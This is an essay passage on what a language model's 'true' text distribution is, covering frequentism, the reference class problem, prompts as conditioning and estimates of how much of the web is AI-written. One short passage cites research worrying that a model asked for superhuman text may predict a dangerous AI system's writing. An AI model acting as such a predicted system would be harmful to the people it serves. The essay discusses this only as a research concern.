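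Fisher saw nothing false in this, because any set of independent measurements is a random sample of what the same causes could produce. Web pages fit this description badly because people copy and answer each other, so the pages aren't independent, and the causes that produce them keep changing. Fisher thought every practical statistician should often ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" In *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925), he conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needs a more precise logical specification.

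Some philosophers have tried to turn this idea into a definition of probability. According to hypothetical frequentism, the probability of an outcome is the share of trials in which it would occur if the trials went on forever. One of Alan Hájek's objections in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009) is that there may be no fact about how an endless series of coin tosses would turn out. A fair coin could land heads every time, even though the probability of that is zero.

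Another objection is that the share of infinitely many internets that contain a given article depends on the order in which we list them. Suppose that heads and tails alternate forever, so that the share of heads settles at one half. If we list the same tosses in a different order, taking two heads and then one tail each time, the share of heads settles at two thirds. The new list still includes every toss, because neither heads nor tails ever run out. Coin tosses at least happen in a particular order, whereas infinitely many internets have no order of their own.

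In *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, Pruss (2012) judged fourteen of the fifteen arguments strong against the standard version of the view. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* defends a more modest version, which treats the infinite sequence as an inexact description of real trials instead of a separate world. This is enough for most work on language models, because researchers compare predictors on a finite set of held-out texts and never need the rest of the population. But it doesn't cover an article better than anyone has written, because no held-out text shows how probable such an article should be.

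### One article in three collections

Even an ordinary article has no single probability. As Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability may depend on which class we choose. For example, a man's chance of dying this year depends on whether we count him among 50-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners.

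Suppose an oceanographer writes an article about tides. Each time she writes something, the chance that it is exactly this article is $2^{-3000}$, and nobody else would ever write it. A standard error message, by comparison, makes up one in a thousand texts on the web. For simplicity, suppose her work in each collection is typical of everything she writes.

| Collection | Her share of the texts | Log-probability of her article | Log-probability of the error message |
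|---|---|---|---|
| Her own work | all | −3,000 | minus infinity |
| Chapters and essays in books | about 1 in 17 million | −3,024 | minus infinity |
| The internet | about 1 in a billion | −3,030 | −10 |

Moving from her own work to the whole internet lowers the article's log-probability by 30 bits, the information needed to pick her out from all the other authors. The other texts that only she would write lose the same 30 bits, so their ranking doesn't change. But the error message goes from impossible to about $10^{909}$ times more likely than the article. If "books" meant whole books instead of chapters and essays, the article would have a probability of zero there too.

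We could keep narrowing the collection, first to her articles about tides, then to those she published on a particular day. The narrowest collection contains only this article and gives it a probability of 1. Barnett suggested using "the reference class of things we care about", so people who care about different things would choose different collections.

Defining probability without frequencies wouldn't avoid the problem. Hájek argues that versions of the other main theories of probability have it too, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and that the theories that avoid it give little guidance on how to reason. His answer is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. The article has one probability given her work and another given the internet, and there is no further fact about how probable it is. He concedes that this doesn't tell us which probability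 to use.

Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (2025), separate the problem for one individual from the problem of making many predictions at once. They argue that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the second but can't solve the first. In the same way, a test on a million held-out pages can show which of two models predicts web pages better, even if nobody can say what the true probability of the article about tides is.

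### Asking for a better writer

A language model uses conditional probabilities all the time, and a prompt is a way of choosing a reference class. If $c$ is the prompt, the model's continuation $x$ should follow

$$P(x\mid c)=\frac{P(c,x)}{P(c)}.$$

If the prompt makes a good author likely, the continuation should be good too, even if most text is poor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores how far this could go by treating a language model as a predictor of the world that observes it only through the text people collect for training. On this view, the model takes a prompt to mean that certain words have appeared in that collection, and infers what kind of world would have produced them.

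Hubinger and colleagues tried this on an unsolved problem, how to make sure that advanced AI systems do what people want. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote an opening that claimed the report presented a full solution but contained only general remarks. They point out that such a prompt makes the model predict an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

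A more ambitious prompt would ask for research from the future, such as a particular research forum's posts from 2050. This target is better defined than other internets because people can eventually collect the real texts. But a page dated 2050 in today's training data is almost certainly fiction or a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the models of the time mostly predicted what someone writing now would write under a future date. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be fake, even if it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. The evidence was messy, since the model sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted it again with the date 2100.

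One proposal is to train the model on texts in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. Developers could also attach the true date and web address to every training document and then ask the model for a document with a future date. Either method might teach a model to make real forecasts, but most of its training examples would require it to predict only a short way ahead.

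### A proof that people have "verified extensively"

In a forum discussion about whether human ability limits language models, a commenter suggested prompting a model with text like "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:". The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The commenter speculated that a future model might continue with a valid proof, even if no human whose work was in the training data could have found one.

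Whether the target favours a valid proof depends on who usually writes such sentences. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{genuine}\mid c)=\frac{\Pr(\text{genuine})\,\Pr(c\mid\text{genuine})}{\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(c\mid s)},$$

where the sum covers every kind of source $s$ that the sentence might come from. Suppose that for each genuine proof in the target there are 10,000 proofs by cranks and 1,000 hoaxes and pieces of fiction. Suppose also that a tenth of the genuine proofs open with such a sentence, compared with 1% of the crank proofs and 5% of the hoaxes and fiction. The weights are then 0.1, 100 and 50, so the chance that the proof is genuine is about one in 1,500.

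More detail in the prompt can help, depending on how easily other writers could fake it. The next prompt in the table adds a report from a journal's reviewers. Half of the genuine proofs come with such a report, compared with 0.1% of the crank proofs and 20% of the hoaxes and fiction, since a novelist can invent a report as easily as a proof. The last column adds the journal's web address, attached by someone who always labels documents correctly. Half of the remaining genuine proofs have the address, but only one in a million of the others do.

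| Source | Before the prompt | After the opening sentence | After the reviewers' report | After the web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine proof | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Crank | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |
| Hoax or fiction | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Chance that it is genuine | 0.009% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 99.96% |

The reviewers' report nearly rules out cranks but not fiction, and the web address rules out both. Hubinger and colleagues recommend such details for the same reason. They would also tell the model that the document didn't first appear on April 1, that reliable news outlets covered it, and that known researchers signed statements endorsing it.

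The table leaves out another kind of source, people writing about prompts. The sentence about the Riemann hypothesis appears on at least one real page, the forum discussion itself, where a remark about language models follows it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model may treat an unlikely document as a prompt and continue it with more prompt text.

Bayes' rule also can't raise a probability of zero. If the target covers only what present-day people would ever write, and none of them would ever find a proof, the first row of the table is zero in every column. The prompt, however detailed, then elicits the writing of the best crank or the best novelist. For the prompt to elicit a proof, the target has to include writers who succeed where present-day people fail, so we again have to choose the other internets.

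Even if the target favours a genuine proof, the model still has to find one. The right continuation may be certain under $P$ but beyond the reach of any program people can build, as with Yudkowsky's list of primes. A weaker model will make a mistake somewhere, and the mistake then becomes part of the context. It counts as evidence that the author is a crank, so the rest of the proof may get worse even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

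Asking for better text can also select a different kind of writer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players would most likely have been human grandmasters in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022. Something similar may be happening in mathematics now that OpenAI has published hundreds of proofs by a model. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this mainly because a model that predicts the writing of a dangerous AI system might produce something dangerous. It also affects the definition of the true distribution, because a prompt for text beyond what people can write may describe a machine's work instead of a better human's.

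### An author with a thousand years

Another way to keep a human standard is to imagine an idealised author, such as the oceanographer with a thousand years to work on her article and any help she wants. Hubinger and colleagues hope to use models for something similar, predicting what a long research process would produce in a world that differs from ours. Present-day people fall short of such a standard because they don't have the time, so a model could write better than all of them and still not meet it.

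For small improvements, researchers could sample from this target by paying the oceanographer to work on her article for one, two or three days. Suppose that readers consider the article excellent 20% of the time after one day, and that each further day gives her another independent 20% chance of writing an excellent draft. Her rate then rises to 36% after two days, 49% after three and practically 100% after a thousand. If instead she can never exceed 80%, and each further day closes a quarter of the remaining gap, her rates for the first three days are 20%, 35% and 46%.

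With 100 articles at each length, the random error is about five percentage points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two cases. They differ by 20 points after a thousand days, and nobody has data for a thousand years. It also isn't clear what the words describe, because she might lose interest in tides after a decade or come to prefer a style that no present-day reader could follow. Hájek's complaint about endless coin tosses also applies, because there may be no fact about what she would write.

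A model can still give an answer. As Hubinger and colleagues explain, the worlds that a prompt selects exist only in the model's expectations and beliefs. But if those beliefs define what the idealised author would write, Shah's objection applies again, with the model in place of X.

To avoid this, somebody has to say what the extra time is for. If it is for correcting errors, a fact-checker can measure progress without imagining an oceanographer who has lived a thousand years. If it is for writing something readers like better, readers can compare real drafts. The idealised author makes these standards easier to imagine, but they have to come from somewhere else. If she gets help from a language model, that model also helps define the target that people will measure it against.

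### How much of the web models write

The real web already contains text produced by machines. Some of it appeared long before ChatGPT, including the moves of chess engines in games that people posted, but most of the machine-written prose came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI vary widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use to train models. It estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or revised. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 10,000 English pages from the same archive in July 2026 and found signs of AI writing in 10%.

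Both figures cover pages of every age, including many that people wrote before ChatGPT. The share is higher among new pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports an estimate of about 35% for English-language websites new in mid-2025. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts the share at half for new English articles. Graphite is a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results.

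| Estimate | Texts | Date | Share with model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages of any age, English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, English | July 2026 | 35% |
| The Decoder | New websites, English | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles and lists, English | Early 2026 | 50% |

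None of these is close to the 90% by 2026 that the European police agency Europol predicted in 2022, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain than the gap between old and new pages, because both studies used the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English and adjusted their results for errors. They estimated false alarms from pages older than ChatGPT, and missed cases from collections of text of known origin.

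If $p$ is the true share, $s$ the share of model-written pages that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of human pages it flags by mistake, then the share it flags is

$$ps+(1-p)f.$$

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so $f$ is roughly 0.01. For the formula to give 10% when $p$ is 24%, $s$ would have to be about 0.39, so the adjustment could explain the whole gap only if the detector missed about three in five of the pages with model-written text. That is possible if many of those pages contain only light revisions, but other differences probably matter too. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text on each page, including menus and notices that may have obscured signs of model-written text. Language doesn't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found model-written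 text more often on English pages than on others.

The two groups also didn't rely on the detector's verdict for any single page. When the Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same company, the two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. Much of that agreement is unsurprising, because most pages are plainly human and any two detectors will agree on those. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61. The 35% figure for recent pages is also uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical.

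Graphite averaged the results of three detectors and tested each one. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT, and missed an average of at most 2% of the articles that Graphite had three current models write. Errors of this size hardly affect the result. If a detector with a false alarm rate of 1.8% and a miss rate of 1.4% flags half of all articles, the formula gives a true share of 49.8%. But Graphite didn't test the detectors on model drafts edited by a person, which may be more common than articles written entirely by a model.

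Graphite's estimate of the model-written share of new pages has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages grew faster after January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. Both can be true, because the share among all pages keeps rising as long as new pages contain more model-written text than old ones.

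These numbers also depend on whether "the internet" means the pages that exist, the pages that people read, or the pages that a crawler can reach. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many well-connected sites link to them, and their estimates ranged from 11.6% for the most central group to 27.5% for the least central. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of model use on around 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Graphite found that just 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search were machine-written, according to Axios. Common Crawl also misses many sites that charge readers, where people presumably write most of the text.

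### When models help to define the target

If the target is text found on the internet, then it is now a mixture. Let $H$ be the distribution of pages that people write alone, $M$ the distribution of pages that contain model-written text, and $\lambda$ the share of the second kind. Then

$$P=(1-\lambda)H+\lambda M,\qquad D(H\,\|\,P)\le\log_2\frac{1}{1-\lambda},\qquad D(M\,\|\,P)\le\log_2\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

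With $\lambda$ at 24%, text that people write alone can diverge from the target by up to 0.40 bits, and pages that models helped to write by up to 2.06 bits. For new English articles, with $\lambda$ at one half, both limits are 1 bit. The definition no longer guarantees that people are optimal, and a program that reproduced the whole mixture would match the target better than they do. It would be odd to call that program superhuman, since it would have to produce machine-written spam at the right rate.

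The mixture also undermines Barnett's argument that a model's articles have an extremely low probability because no human would write them. Once enough people post such articles, they are internet articles like any others. Even a slip that no human makes has a positive probability under this target if models make it online. Future models trained on these pages will then reproduce the slip, and their output will add to the next version of the target. The target therefore changes over time, whereas Fisher assumed a die that stays in its original condition.

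Researchers could keep almost all model-written text out of the target distribution by using only text from before November 2022, but that target becomes a worse standard every year. An accurate article about the events of 2026 has a tiny probability under it, because nobody in 2022 knew what would happen. An article that describes the world as it was in 2022 would have a much higher probability.

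The other option is to keep new text only if a human wrote it, but the words alone don't show whether one did. *There is no such thing as human-generated text* illustrates this with a thought experiment. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are $10^{300}$ possible texts of 100 words, and a complete list of them would contain everything that a person or a program could write within those limits. Whether a human wrote one of them is a fact about its history. Detectors infer that history from style, and they make mistakes in both directions, as they did with the essays by non-native speakers and the models fine-tuned on well-known authors. If developers filter their data with a detector, the target becomes whatever the detector classifies as human writing.

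Complete records of how each text was written would solve that problem, but not mixed authorship. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that the relationship between people and AI is now "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". Suppose the oceanographer writes 60% of her article and a model writes the rest. The article counts as human-written under the rule Axios describes from Graphite's earlier study, because she wrote more than half of it. In the newer study, it counts as machine-written if GPTZero, one of the three detectors, labels it "mixed". Visokay and colleagues would also count it as machine-written, because they include any page where a model generated or revised text.

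If an article written with a model's help counts as human, the human-defined target will improve as models do, because people will use them to write better. A model working alone could then never beat "humans" at matching the target, even if it had written most of their best sentences. If such an article doesn't count, the target will come to represent only the people who still write without help, and they may not be the best writers.
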